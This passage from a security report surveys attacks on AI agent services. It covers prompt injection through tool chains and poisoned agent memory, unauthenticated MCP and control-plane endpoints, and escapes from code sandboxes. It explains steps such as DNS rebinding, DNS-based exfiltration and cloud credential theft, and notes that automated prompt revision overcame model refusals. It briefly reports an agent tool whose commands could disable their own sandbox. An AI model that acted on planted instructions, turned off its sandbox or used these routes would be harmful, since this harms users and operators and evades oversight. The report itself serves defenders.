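| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |

The 7.7% miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, since 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the test set only because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, which gives a miss rate of about 16% for that group.

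The false alarms come partly from a difference in definitions. Cisco's scanner tends to flag tools that are powerful by design, which Sun and colleagues don't count as vulnerable. A company deciding whether to install a server may want to know about both powerful tools and vulnerable ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried five models in two roles, as the writer and judge of the test prompts and as the agent under attack. With GPT-5.4 mini writing the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model it attacked. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing them, it triggered flaws on at most two, because Haiku refused to help. But when Haiku was the agent under attack, it carried out attacks that GPT-5.4 mini had written, and VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 83 servers.

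In TicketOracle, by contrast, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found large differences between the models they attacked. They sent every model nearly the same requests, whereas VIPER-MCP revises its prompts when they fail, which may explain why the choice of target model mattered less in its tests. The five models were also smaller or older, so the result may not hold for the most resistant models of late 2026.

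### Flaws that appear only when tools are combined

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, saves it as a file and runs it. Each tool works as intended and each step makes sense for the task, but together they let whoever wrote an unknown web page run a program on the host.

Testing the tools separately would probably miss this. The search, download and save tools never execute anything, and the last tool is supposed to run programs. The danger comes from the program's source, which the file may not show by the time the agent runs it.

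Data can move between tools directly or through storage. It moves directly when the agent uses one tool's output as another tool's argument, such as when the search returns a web address and the agent gives it to the download tool. Storage can be a file, a database record or a cache, for example. In the patch example, the last tool receives only the file name "patch.py", so a check on that argument might miss the dangerous text inside the file.

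ChainFuzzer looks for both kinds of connection. Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them, of which 199 could pass their input to a sink. It works backwards from each of those tools and links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one can store something that the other later reads or runs. This produces many combinations that an agent is unlikely to use, so a language model discards them. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining 2,388 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

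The next problem is getting the agent to follow a chain. On a sample of 200 chains, the first prompts led the agent through the whole chain in 27.05% of runs. ChainFuzzer compares each record of tool calls with the intended chain to find where they diverge, for example because an earlier step never created a file that a later one needs. It then edits the part of the prompt responsible and tries again, which raised the rate to 95.45%. The rate measures how often the tools ran in the intended order, not how often an attack worked.

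ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of the flaws needed more than one tool. Models often blocked or weakened the harmful test values at first, but most of these attacks succeeded after automatic revision, so refusals were an unreliable barrier here too.

The harmful text came from outside content, such as a web page or file, in 140 of the 365 cases and from the user's prompt in the rest. Outside content was the more common source for server-side request forgery (53 of 97 cases), which is plausible because agents often take the next address to visit from a page they have just read.

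### Content that the agent stores and uses later

Stored text can also outlast the conversation it came from, because many agents keep notes about a user's preferences or a project's rules and load them into later conversations. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent writes one with the wrong recipient. Since the task otherwise succeeds, the user has little reason to look for an attack.

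Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide such an attack into four stages: the text enters the system, the agent stores it, a later session loads it, and it changes what the agent does. They tested the attack in 486 cases involving shopping, travel and finance agents. In each case they gave the agent the attacker's request, ended the session and deleted the conversation, but kept the agent's files and memory. They then started a new session with an innocent request.

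Averaged over five models, the agent stored the attacker's text in 77.4% of cases. A later session loaded the text in 86.3% of those cases, and the agent acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it was loaded. Overall, 41.9% of the attacks succeeded.

The attack tended to fail at different stages in different models. GLM-5.1 stored the text in only 37% to 57% of cases, depending on the type of agent, but acted on it at least 78% of the time once a session had loaded it. Llama 3.1 8B stored the text in at least 85% of cases but acted on it no more than 40% of the time. A tester who checked only what the agent stored would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

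Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those meant to change its preferences. These figures count altered answers and tool calls, so few of the successes may have involved a sink. Stored text can still reach one, however. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who presents a command for deleting files as a maintenance rule. The agent saves the rule in long-term memory as if it were the user's preference. It later retrieves the rule and passes the command to an execution tool, which deletes the agent's workspace.

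Some kinds of memory are harder to poison than others. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that read instructions from files in the user's workspace. Outside content rarely got the agents to overwrite these files, but harmful instructions already in them could affect both the current session and later ones. The evidence that overwriting is rare is weaker, because it comes from exploratory attempts, and the main experiments began with the harmful text already in place.

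The contrast with the 77.4% storage rate probably comes from what the attacker asked for. Xie and colleagues gave their agents the attacker's request directly, and saving information was one of the agents' ordinary functions. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that coding agents treat their instruction files as more privileged. They also note that users often copy such files from public repositories, so an attacker may not need to persuade the agent to write anything.

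The data-analysis service also stores text in its saved results. A customer could upload a stranger's spreadsheet and save a summary that repeats an instruction hidden in a cell. Weeks later, the database tool might return that summary while the model is writing a Python program. To find this flaw, a tester would have to keep the stored data between sessions, as Xie and colleagues did.

### Comparing the three counts

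| | AgentFuzz | VIPER-MCP | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tested | 20 agents, each with over 1,000 GitHub stars | 39,884 MCP server repositories | 20 agents, each with at least 2,000 GitHub stars |
| Flaws confirmed | 34 | 106 | 365 |
| CVE identifiers | 23 | 67 | None reported |
| Evidence required | Test value reaches the sink, then a manual attack succeeds | Observable effect | Depends on the type of sink |
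| Tools designed to run code or commands | No stated exclusion | Excluded | No stated exclusion |
| Model under attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1 |

ChainFuzzer found more than ten times as many flaws as AgentFuzz, although 13 of their 20 applications were the same. Much of the difference comes from combinations of tools, since only 63 of the 365 flaws ChainFuzzer found involved a single tool. But those 365 flaws end in only 199 tools, so ChainFuzzer must have counted some tools more than once, probably because several chains lead to them. Repairing one such tool might remove several flaws from the total.

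ChainFuzzer's standard of evidence also varies by type of flaw. For its 121 command injection flaws, it required only that attacker-influenced text reach the function that runs commands. For code injection, it also required the test code to produce a visible effect. ChainFuzzer would count the patch example as a flaw, but VIPER-MCP would exclude the example's last step because the tool used there is meant to run programs.

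All three research teams had the source code and could monitor the software from the inside. An outsider attacking a private service has neither advantage and would take longer to find the flaws. But if the service is built on a public project, the attacker can install a copy and test it the same way.

AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer found exploitable flaws in popular agent projects. Their results are a poor guide to how common such flaws are in private commercial services, whose developers may be more careful or may get less outside scrutiny. The results also do not measure how many public services ran the vulnerable versions.

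The models under attack are no longer current, and a newer one might pass on fewer harmful values. But the call to eval would still be in the code, and testers and attackers can use newer models too. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write ChainFuzzer's prompts and expect a stronger model to find more flaws.

The company that runs the data-analysis service has its source code, so it could test its tools the same way. Because the Python tool runs code by design, the company could put a marker file in one test account's uploads and count an attack as successful only if a prompt from another test account retrieves it.

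## Attacks that reach the server without going through the model

AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP and ChainFuzzer all attack through a model, as a customer would. A network attacker connects directly to the host's open ports and may not need the model. Besides its customer page, an agent service has a control plane, the interfaces that people and programs use to configure, start and manage its agents and tools. Someone who reaches the control plane can often run a tool directly, with arguments of their choice.

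Attacking the server directly avoids most of the uncertainty of attacking through a model, which may refuse, choose another tool or change the input the attacker wants passed to the tool. An endpoint (an address at which a server accepts requests) handles the same request the same way each time, so an attack that works once should work on every server with the same version and settings. Switching to a model that resists prompt injection doesn't help, because the model never receives the attack.

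### Tool endpoints without a login

Ruflo is an open-source program for running teams of AI agents, with more than 66,500 stars on GitHub. Its agents reach the operating system, the databases and their stored memory through an MCP bridge. Noma Security, which found the flaw, described the bridge to SecurityWeek as "the single point through which every agent action flows". The bridge offered 233 tools, including one that ran shell commands.

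The bridge required no login and, by default, listened on all the machine's network connections, not just on loopback (127.0.0.1), which only programs on the same machine can reach. Unless a firewall blocked the port, anyone on the internet could run a command by sending one web request that named the shell tool. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could then steal the keys for model providers, read users' conversations and plant false entries in the agents' memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, the attacker's shell ran inside the bridge's container, so the attack did not necessarily give control of the whole machine.

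Ruflo's bridge didn't check permission on every request, as an ordinary web service does. Skipping that check would have been safe only if nobody except Ruflo's own agents could connect to the bridge, but the default network settings let others connect. Noma reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours. The bridge now listens only on loopback by default, the server restricts the shell tool, and the conversation database requires a login. Noma advises anyone whose server was exposed to replace the provider keys, rebuild the containers and inspect the agents' memory, because updating the software doesn't undo what an attacker has already done.

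MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) includes a July 9 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of the severe flaw in Ruflo. CISA listed no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

Two surveys give different impressions of how common vulnerable MCP servers are. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes an automated review of about 300 official MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in three, including missing authentication in the server for the database Apache Pinot. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* describes an internet scan that found 1,862 running MCP servers with no authentication. The two results are compatible, because many people may install the same badly configured program. The scan's total doesn't show how many of those servers offered dangerous tools.

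A login page doesn't protect a server if another address lets visitors skip it. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes such a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, which IBM disclosed in October 2026. Langflow's automatic login address gave an administrator's session to anyone who contacted it. Earlier fixes had shortened the session but hadn't stopped Langflow from issuing it to strangers.

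### Imported configuration that names a command

Paperclip is an open-source control plane that groups agents into "companies", each with its own tasks and settings. A user can import a company from a bundle of files that defines its agents. An agent may use Paperclip's process adapter, which starts a program on the host. The agent's settings specify which program. The adapter is meant to run programs, so its safety depends on who can configure and start an agent.

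Sagi Layani of the security company Oasis Security describes how an outsider could do both. Layani, in *Breaking the Paperclip*, gives these steps for CVE-2026-41679:

1. The attacker registers an account. By default, Paperclip let anyone register and did not verify email addresses.
2. The attacker requests a long-lasting API key and approves the request from the same account. Paperclip did not require anyone else's approval.
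3. The attacker uses the key to import a company. The bundle defines an agent that uses the process adapter, along with a command for it to run.
4. The attacker starts the agent, and Paperclip runs the command with the server's privileges.

Step 3 should have failed, because only an administrator could create a company through the normal route. The import route also created a company, but it accepted the attacker's less privileged key. Layani explains that Paperclip checked imports as if they only transferred data, when they also installed something the server could run.

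In the ordinary client-server model, the developer chooses the server's operations before a request arrives. A settings file can add to those operations without containing any code, by naming a program for the server to start. If a company reviews changes to its code but lets customers upload agent settings without review, those customers can change what its server does as much as a code change could.

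Paperclip now requires administrator rights to import a new company. The security firm Field Effect says the patched version dates from April 16, 2026, and that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks, has a module for this attack. An attacker therefore needs little skill to exploit a server that still runs an unpatched version.

The patched version also added missing checks to several other endpoints. Paperclip's shared code had let unauthenticated requests through, so developers had to remember to reject them in each operation. If the shared code had denied these requests by default, a forgotten check would have inconvenienced users instead of creating a security hole.

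GitLab's advisory database lists another flaw in Paperclip, CVE-2026-41208. Someone with an agent's credential could put shell commands in that agent's settings, and the server would run them while preparing the agent's workspace. A malicious or compromised agent could do this too, so an attack that starts with a prompt might still reach the control plane.

### Local services that trust the same machine

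Binding a service to the loopback address, as Ruflo's maintainer did, keeps other machines from connecting to it directly. But every program on the same machine can still connect, including a web browser displaying an untrusted page.

Paperclip's local mode, intended for developers working on their own computers, treated every request that arrived through loopback as an administrator's. Browsers partly protect such services by letting a script on a web page freely exchange data only with the site the page came from. However, the browser identifies that site by its name, not by its IP address, and the name's owner can use the domain name system (DNS) to change which addresses the name points to.

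An attacker can exploit this with DNS rebinding. In Layani's demonstration, the attacker's domain resolved to two addresses, the attacker's server and 127.0.0.1, which is the developer's own machine. When a developer opened the site, the browser loaded a page from the attacker's server. That server then stopped responding, so the browser tried 127.0.0.1. The domain had not changed, so the browser let the page's script send requests to Paperclip and read the replies. The script imported a company and started its agent, and Paperclip ran the attacker's command.

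The mistake was to assume that only the machine's own user could send a request through loopback. Paperclip now checks the Host header, the part of a web request that contains the name of the site the browser is trying to reach. After rebinding, this header still contains the attacker's site name, so Paperclip rejects the request.

Microsoft researchers found a related attack, which they call AutoJack, in the development code of AutoGen Studio, a tool for prototyping agents. One of its endpoints started MCP servers by running a command from the request's URL. The login code skipped this endpoint because the developers expected it to check logins itself, but it didn't. The only remaining protection was a rule that the connection had to come from a page on localhost.

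In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent on the same machine as AutoGen Studio to summarize a web page. The agent opened the page in its browser, and a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio and started the calculator. Microsoft explains that the connection passed the localhost rule because the agent's browser was on the same machine. That explanation seems incomplete because a browser normally reports the site a page came from, no matter who opened it. The rule was weak in any case, because a program run by an agent's code-execution tool can report any origin.

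AutoJack only needs the model to open a malicious page, which is a routine task. The model never has to write a harmful command, so it has no chance to refuse one. Microsoft notes that its filter for injected prompts can sometimes catch text that steers an agent to such a page, but cannot intercept the script that runs afterwards.

The data-analysis service's web-fetching tool can reject internal addresses because the model has to supply the address the tool will contact. That check would not be enough if the company replaced the tool with a full browser. The model could supply an ordinary outside address, and a script on that page could then contact an internal address that the model never supplied. The company would need to restrict every connection the browser makes.

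Microsoft put the endpoint behind the normal login and changed it so that it no longer accepts a command in the web address. The server now stores the settings from an earlier request, and the later connection can refer to them only by an identifier. The vulnerable endpoint never appeared in a packaged release, so the flaw exposed only people who had built AutoGen Studio from the development code.

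The data-analysis service has a simpler version of the problem, because its Python tool runs customers' programs on the host. A customer could use it to contact any service on loopback, without DNS rebinding or a browser. The company therefore needs a login on every internal service those programs can reach, and the password can't be in a file the programs can read.

### The dispute over MCP configuration

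Other programs besides AutoGen Studio also ran whatever command an MCP configuration contained. In MCP's stdio mode, an application starts an MCP server as a program on its own machine and exchanges text with it. To start the server, the application gives a command to MCP's software development kit (SDK), a library Anthropic created and offers in several programming languages, and the SDK runs the command.

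In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described services that let users supply the command for starting an MCP server. The SDK ran whatever command it was given and returned an error only afterwards if the command had not started an MCP server. OX's researchers used this to run commands on six live platforms belonging to other companies.

One of the six was Letta, a platform for building agents. Its web page let customers connect only to remote MCP servers, but its own server also accepted stdio settings. OX Security's researchers changed the request after it left the page, and Letta's production server ran their command. MITRE's address-change example shows the same mistake. Another product, Flowise, allowed only certain programs, but one of them had an option to run any other command.

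OX calls this a design flaw in MCP, arguing that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger themselves. OX proposed that the SDK accept only commands the developer had listed in advance, or at least require the developer to turn on an option whose name warns of the risk.

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. LangChain, whose software passes commands to the SDK, also called it expected. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and state that developers are responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project also warns in its policy that the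 stdio mode "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

Anthropic's statement about file changes applies to a desktop program whose user edits their own settings, but not to Letta, where a customer supplied the command and the company's server ran it. Even on the desktop, the user's approval may not be meaningful. OX found that the programming editor Windsurf could change its MCP settings after a prompt injection without showing the user what would change.

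Anthropic argues more convincingly that a function for starting programs has to run the command it receives. Cantina, a security company that examined the Python and TypeScript SDKs, found that both pass the configured command directly to the code that starts a new process. This is dangerous only if an untrusted person can influence the command, which depends on the application. So OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is much less certain than its six demonstrations.

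Even so, a safer default would probably prevent many mistakes, as better defaults did for SQL injection. Contrary to what OX suggests, it wouldn't fix everything, because some developers would turn on the risky option. Flowise's experience also shows that a list of permitted programs is too weak if users can still choose the arguments. A company that builds an agent service can write each complete command itself and let customers choose among them by name, without waiting for Anthropic to change the default.

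### Researched attacks and observed attacks

Academic threat models, including the five compared earlier, give these attacks little attention. Attacks through a model are a large field of research. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) alone reviews 78 papers on prompt injection and defences against it. Industry lists are broader. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) has separate categories for improper authentication, missing access control and services that listen on the wrong network connections.

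Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do. In 2025, the security company GreyNoise put several MCP honeypots on the internet, and mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that none received an MCP-specific attack. But Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a later campaign against exposed model and MCP endpoints between December 2025 and January 2026, in which honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions.

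Attackers also act quickly on newly published flaws. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many model providers and holds the keys for them. The flaw was disclosed on April 10, 2026, and the first attempts to exploit it reached Zenity's decoys within days. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow within 20 hours.

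The most detailed comparison of entry routes is Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which covers decoys running LiteLLM, LangChain, Flowise and similar software. On LiteLLM, attackers used an endpoint that tests MCP settings before saving them. The endpoint ran the command in those settings, much as OX had described in other products. Their command installed a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency, then imitated an MCP server so that the test appeared to succeed. CISA added this flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with a second one that removes the need to log in.

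Wiz also describes attackers who prompted agents to run a command that contacted a machine the attackers controlled. The attackers could confirm from this connection that the attack had worked, even if the agent's answer revealed nothing. In successful sessions, they ended by deploying a cryptominer.

However, Wiz inferred the prompts from the programs that ran on the decoys rather than recovering them. The only installation path it gives is for Node-RED, a workflow automation program that can also run commands without a model. The published evidence therefore doesn't rule out that some of these attackers sent their commands directly.

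| Case | Way in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruflo | Tool endpoint without a login | Research finding, with no exploitation listed by CISA on July 9, 2026 |
| Paperclip, hosted | Open registration, then an import | Research finding, with a public attack module |
| Paperclip, local | Web page in a developer's browser | Researchers' demonstration |
| AutoJack | Web page in an agent's browser | Researchers' demonstration on unreleased code |
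| Letta | Altered request to the MCP settings | Researchers ran a command on the live service |
| LiteLLM | Endpoint for testing MCP settings | Attackers installed a cryptominer on decoys, and researchers report a link to Qilin |
| LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED | Prompts, as Wiz infers | Attackers installed cryptominers on decoys |

There is thus stronger evidence that criminals have broken in through open endpoints than through prompts. Liu, Deng and colleagues showed that prompts can compromise real hosts, but the attackers in that case were researchers.

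Detection methods may exaggerate this difference. A decoy server with an open port attracts automated scanners, but it has no customers and receives no business email, so it will rarely encounter an instruction planted for a particular company's agent. A malicious prompt is also harder to recognize in a log than a request to a vulnerable endpoint, because it may look like any other customer's message. An investigator who finds only that the agent's software started a shell may not be able to tell how the attack began.

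Public records are also biased toward software flaws. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a survey of security practitioners with 6,639 public records. The practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks, but it ranked twelfth in the records. About 95% of the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Ruflo's missing login has an entry in such a database, but a successful prompt injection against one company's private service normally would not.

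Lambros and Wilson used three language models to sort the records. When the models labelled a record as prompt injection, they were right 93% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many prompt injections they missed. We therefore can't conclude from the low rank that prompt injection is rare in practice. Security companies also choose which incidents to publish, and many of them, including Wiz, Oasis and OX, sell products that address the problems they describe.

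Open endpoints are still the first thing for the company that runs the data-analysis service to fix, because attackers are already looking for them, attacks on them work reliably, and the company can find them by scanning its own host from outside. Once more services have closed their endpoints, criminals will have more reason to spend time on attacks through prompts.

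## Sandboxes and how far a compromise reaches

Every customer can run code in the data-analysis service's Python tool, so the harm an attacker can do there depends on what that code can reach. A sandbox limits that reach, but in several of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers could get past one without breaking its isolation, by using a credential, network route or helper function left accessible from inside it.

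### Levels of compromise

| Level | What the attacker controls | Sign that the attacker has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's process | One program, with the permissions of its user account | Code of the attacker's choice runs |
| The container | Every program and file in the container | The code acts as root inside the container |
| The virtual machine | The operating system that runs the containers | The code reads or changes something that exists only outside its container |
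| The cloud account | Whatever the stolen identity may use, such as storage, databases and other machines | The cloud provider accepts a request made with the company's credentials |
| Other customers' environments | Data or sessions that belong to someone else | The code reads or changes another customer's data |

An attacker can skip levels. A program with no special privileges can go straight to the cloud account if it finds a credential, and it can read other customers' files immediately if all uploads are in one folder.

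"Other customers" can mean other users of the data-analysis service or other companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider. The company has to keep its own users apart, while the cloud provider is mainly responsible for keeping the companies apart.

Root access inside a container gives an attacker less control than root access to the host machine. Reports of root access, such as those from LLMSmith's tests on live services, therefore need to specify which one the attacker gained.

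### What each kind of isolation separates

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers on the same machine share one kernel, which gives each container its own view of files and processes. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container.

| Method | What stands between the code and the host | Cost in speed | Cost in function |
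|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The shared kernel | Moderate delay at startup | Small, since most Linux software runs |
| System-call filter | The shared kernel, which refuses some calls | Very low | Programs that need a refused call fail |
| Substitute kernel, such as gVisor | A program that answers most system calls itself | Extra work for each call | Some kernel features are missing |
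| MicroVM, a small virtual machine | A separate kernel and the program that runs the virtual machine | Slower start and more memory than a container | Small for Linux software |
| The user's browser | The code never reaches the host | Can be slow to load | Fewer libraries |

*SideKernel* (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents. The paper explains that a microVM has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host.

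Running code in the browser moves the risk from the host to the customer. If a stranger's spreadsheet led the model to write a harmful program, the program would run on the customer's device. It might also be able to act with the customer's login, unless the page isolated it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five sandbox products on one machine, each with its default settings. They ran 28 checks for leaked details of the host, such as its processor model. They also tested whether code in the sandbox could reach 14 operations that past attacks on Linux had used. They then counted the flaws in the underlying software that were published in the two years to May 2026 and might allow an escape.

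| Product | Isolation | Host details leaked (of 28) | Risky operations reachable (of 14) | Published escape flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Daytona and Microsandbox both left 11 risky operations within reach, but Daytona is more exposed because the host's own kernel handles them. In Microsandbox, a separate kernel inside the microVM does. Microsandbox has no published flaws, but this is weak evidence of safety because the researchers found no continuous automated testing of its underlying software, so perhaps nobody has looked hard for flaws.

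The shared kernel is probably a bigger risk for a container than the four flaws in the table. Public catalogues added about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws in the same two years, and any that an ordinary program can trigger may threaten the host directly.

Default settings can remove a protection that the technology offers. Docker, the most common container software, normally blocks 44 of more than 300 system calls. Daytona started its containers in a privileged mode that turns this filter off, and operators could not turn it back on without changing Daytona's source code. In E2B's self-hosted version, the default copy of Firecracker, the software that runs its microVMs, had not been updated for 399 days. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that capable models can find and exploit known container weaknesses that testers plant. An attacker may therefore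 not need much skill to take advantage of such mistakes.

The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumes one organization running untrusted code on its own machines. It doesn't measure how well the products separate customers from each other, and the data-analysis service also needs that separation.

Stronger isolation usually makes programs slower to start or run. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that restricts a program's files and system calls without a container. The tool added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and Docker was roughly 44 times slower. In a database test, Docker ran at about 76% of the speed measured without isolation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built for training agents, and notes that microVMs start more slowly and use more memory than containers.

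A sandbox can start faster from a saved copy that already has the necessary libraries loaded. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepared a set of small copies for different kinds of program. This cut startup time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing approaches and made whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster.

Another remedy is to keep sandboxes running and reuse them. DeepSeek does this with containers for short function calls. That may be reasonable for one company's own training runs, but in a public service, one customer's program could leave files or background processes for the next customer.

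### Credentials inside a working sandbox

A program normally inherits its environment variables, which are named settings, from the program that started it. Companies often store passwords and keys in them. If the data-analysis service's web server starts the Python tool in the usual way, the tool may inherit the model API key and database password. A customer's program could then print them without needing to escape a sandbox.

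A microVM doesn't protect secrets from code running inside it. On many hosted platforms, according to *Tide* (2026), each agent's microVM holds both the programs that its tools start and the harness, the software that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. Any key stored with the harness is therefore inside the same boundary as the generated code. *Airlock* (2026) proposes a second virtual machine that holds the credentials and enforces the network rules, so that both stay protected even if an attacker takes over the agent's machine.

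Cloud machines also have a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs information about the machine. It can supply temporary credentials for the machine's role, the set of permissions the customer has assigned to it. An attacker who controls a single process can use these credentials to reach the cloud account.

The code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs each session in a Firecracker microVM. None of the published attacks on it broke out of the microVM. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how code inside the interpreter could still read the credentials of the interpreter's role from the metadata service. AWS rejected code that contained certain text associated with the service, but attackers could easily rewrite the code to get past this filter.

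The interpreter was in a network mode called Sandbox, which was supposed to prevent outside access. The researchers obtained the credentials without such access, because the program returned them in its ordinary output. They then used the credentials from their own machine to contact AWS services that the interpreter could not reach. AWS called the access expected behaviour and said customers were responsible for limiting the role's permissions.

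Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a related weakness in the part of AgentCore that runs the agents. The metadata service answered simple requests without requiring a session token. An attacker who could make an agent fetch an internal address, a technique called server-side request forgery, might obtain the agent's credentials without running any code. AWS has required the token for newly deployed agents since February 2026. This makes the forgery harder to exploit, but it doesn't stop code inside an interpreter, which can request a token itself.

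What an attacker can do with the credentials depends on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust (2026), another security company, found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the account's file storage and stored secrets and had full access to one of its database services. In a second investigation, Unit 42 found that the toolkit's default role let one agent read or alter the memory of every other agent in the account, run code in their interpreters, and download their software. AWS now warns customers not to use these default roles in production.

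### Outgoing connections

Blocking outgoing connections can keep stolen data inside a sandbox, but the block must also cover domain name system (DNS) lookups. DNS passes each lookup to a server that the name's owner controls, so a program in the sandbox can send data out in the name it looks up and receive instructions in the reply.

AgentCore's Sandbox mode allowed these lookups, although AWS described it as providing complete isolation. BeyondTrust used them to control an interpreter interactively from outside and to copy files that the interpreter's role could read. BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November and withdrew it, then decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

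AWS had recommended a different mode, in which the interpreter joins a private network that the customer controls. Gębala tested the platform on April 26, 2026, and reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that this mode still leaked lookups unless the customer added a firewall for them. A customer who followed the recommendation without adding the firewall could therefore have been less isolated than one who stayed in the repaired Sandbox mode.

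OpenAI made a similar mistake. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden route from ChatGPT's code sandbox to the internet, through which one malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files. The route used DNS lookups, according to it-daily, and OpenAI closed it in February 2026.

Blocking outgoing connections doesn't stop code from damaging what it is allowed to change. In *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a new system for coding agents, a typical command-line sandbox with network access failed to stop 68 of 80 attacks. Some of these attacks deleted or corrupted files in the project folder, which the sandbox lets the agent change so that it can work.

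### CVE-2026-25592

Generated code usually needs files from the host, and the host needs the results. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has a plugin that sends Python code to Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a Microsoft cloud service. Each session is a remote sandbox with its own files. The plugin includes functions that copy files between the sandbox and the agent's host, and these functions run on the host with the host's privileges.

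Microsoft explains that its developers accidentally made the download function available to the model as a tool in the .NET version of the framework. The model could choose which file to copy and where on the host to save it, and nothing checked the destination. An attacker who could influence the model could have it create a file in the sandbox and copy it to a place where the host would later run it.

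The remote sandbox worked as intended. The harmful program did not affect the host until a trusted function copied it there, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped. The copying function was a confused deputy, because it used the host's authority to write wherever the model's arguments specified.

The upload function had the opposite flaw. It accepted the path of any file on the host, so an attacker could make it copy a key or password file into the sandbox, where generated code could read it. The Python version of the framework had this flaw too.

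Microsoft removed the download function from the model's list of tools, which breaks the attack even if an injected prompt completely controls the model. It also added a check that limits the function to approved folders, in case a developer's own code passes it an unsafe path. Developers have to turn on the path check for uploads themselves.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), published in February, classifies the download flaw as path traversal and gives 1.71.0 as the first safe version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) rates its severity at 9.9 out of 10. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592*, CISA lists no known exploitation as of February 9 and judges that attackers could not readily automate the attack.

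Other tools have had related flaws. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* describes agents that could change configuration files from inside a sandbox. A program outside the sandbox later trusted those files and ran the attacker's code. Cymulate reproduced the pattern in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

DeepSeek Harness is a tool for running coding agents on a developer's own machine. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that commands inside the sandbox could turn it off through the tool's control interface, which required no login. DeepSeek fixed this in August 2026. Even when on, the sandbox restricted only where commands could write, so commands could still read the developer's other files and use the network.

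### From a container to the machine underneath

The Azure service behind Semantic Kernel's plugin also runs code for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack that passed through several levels of compromise:

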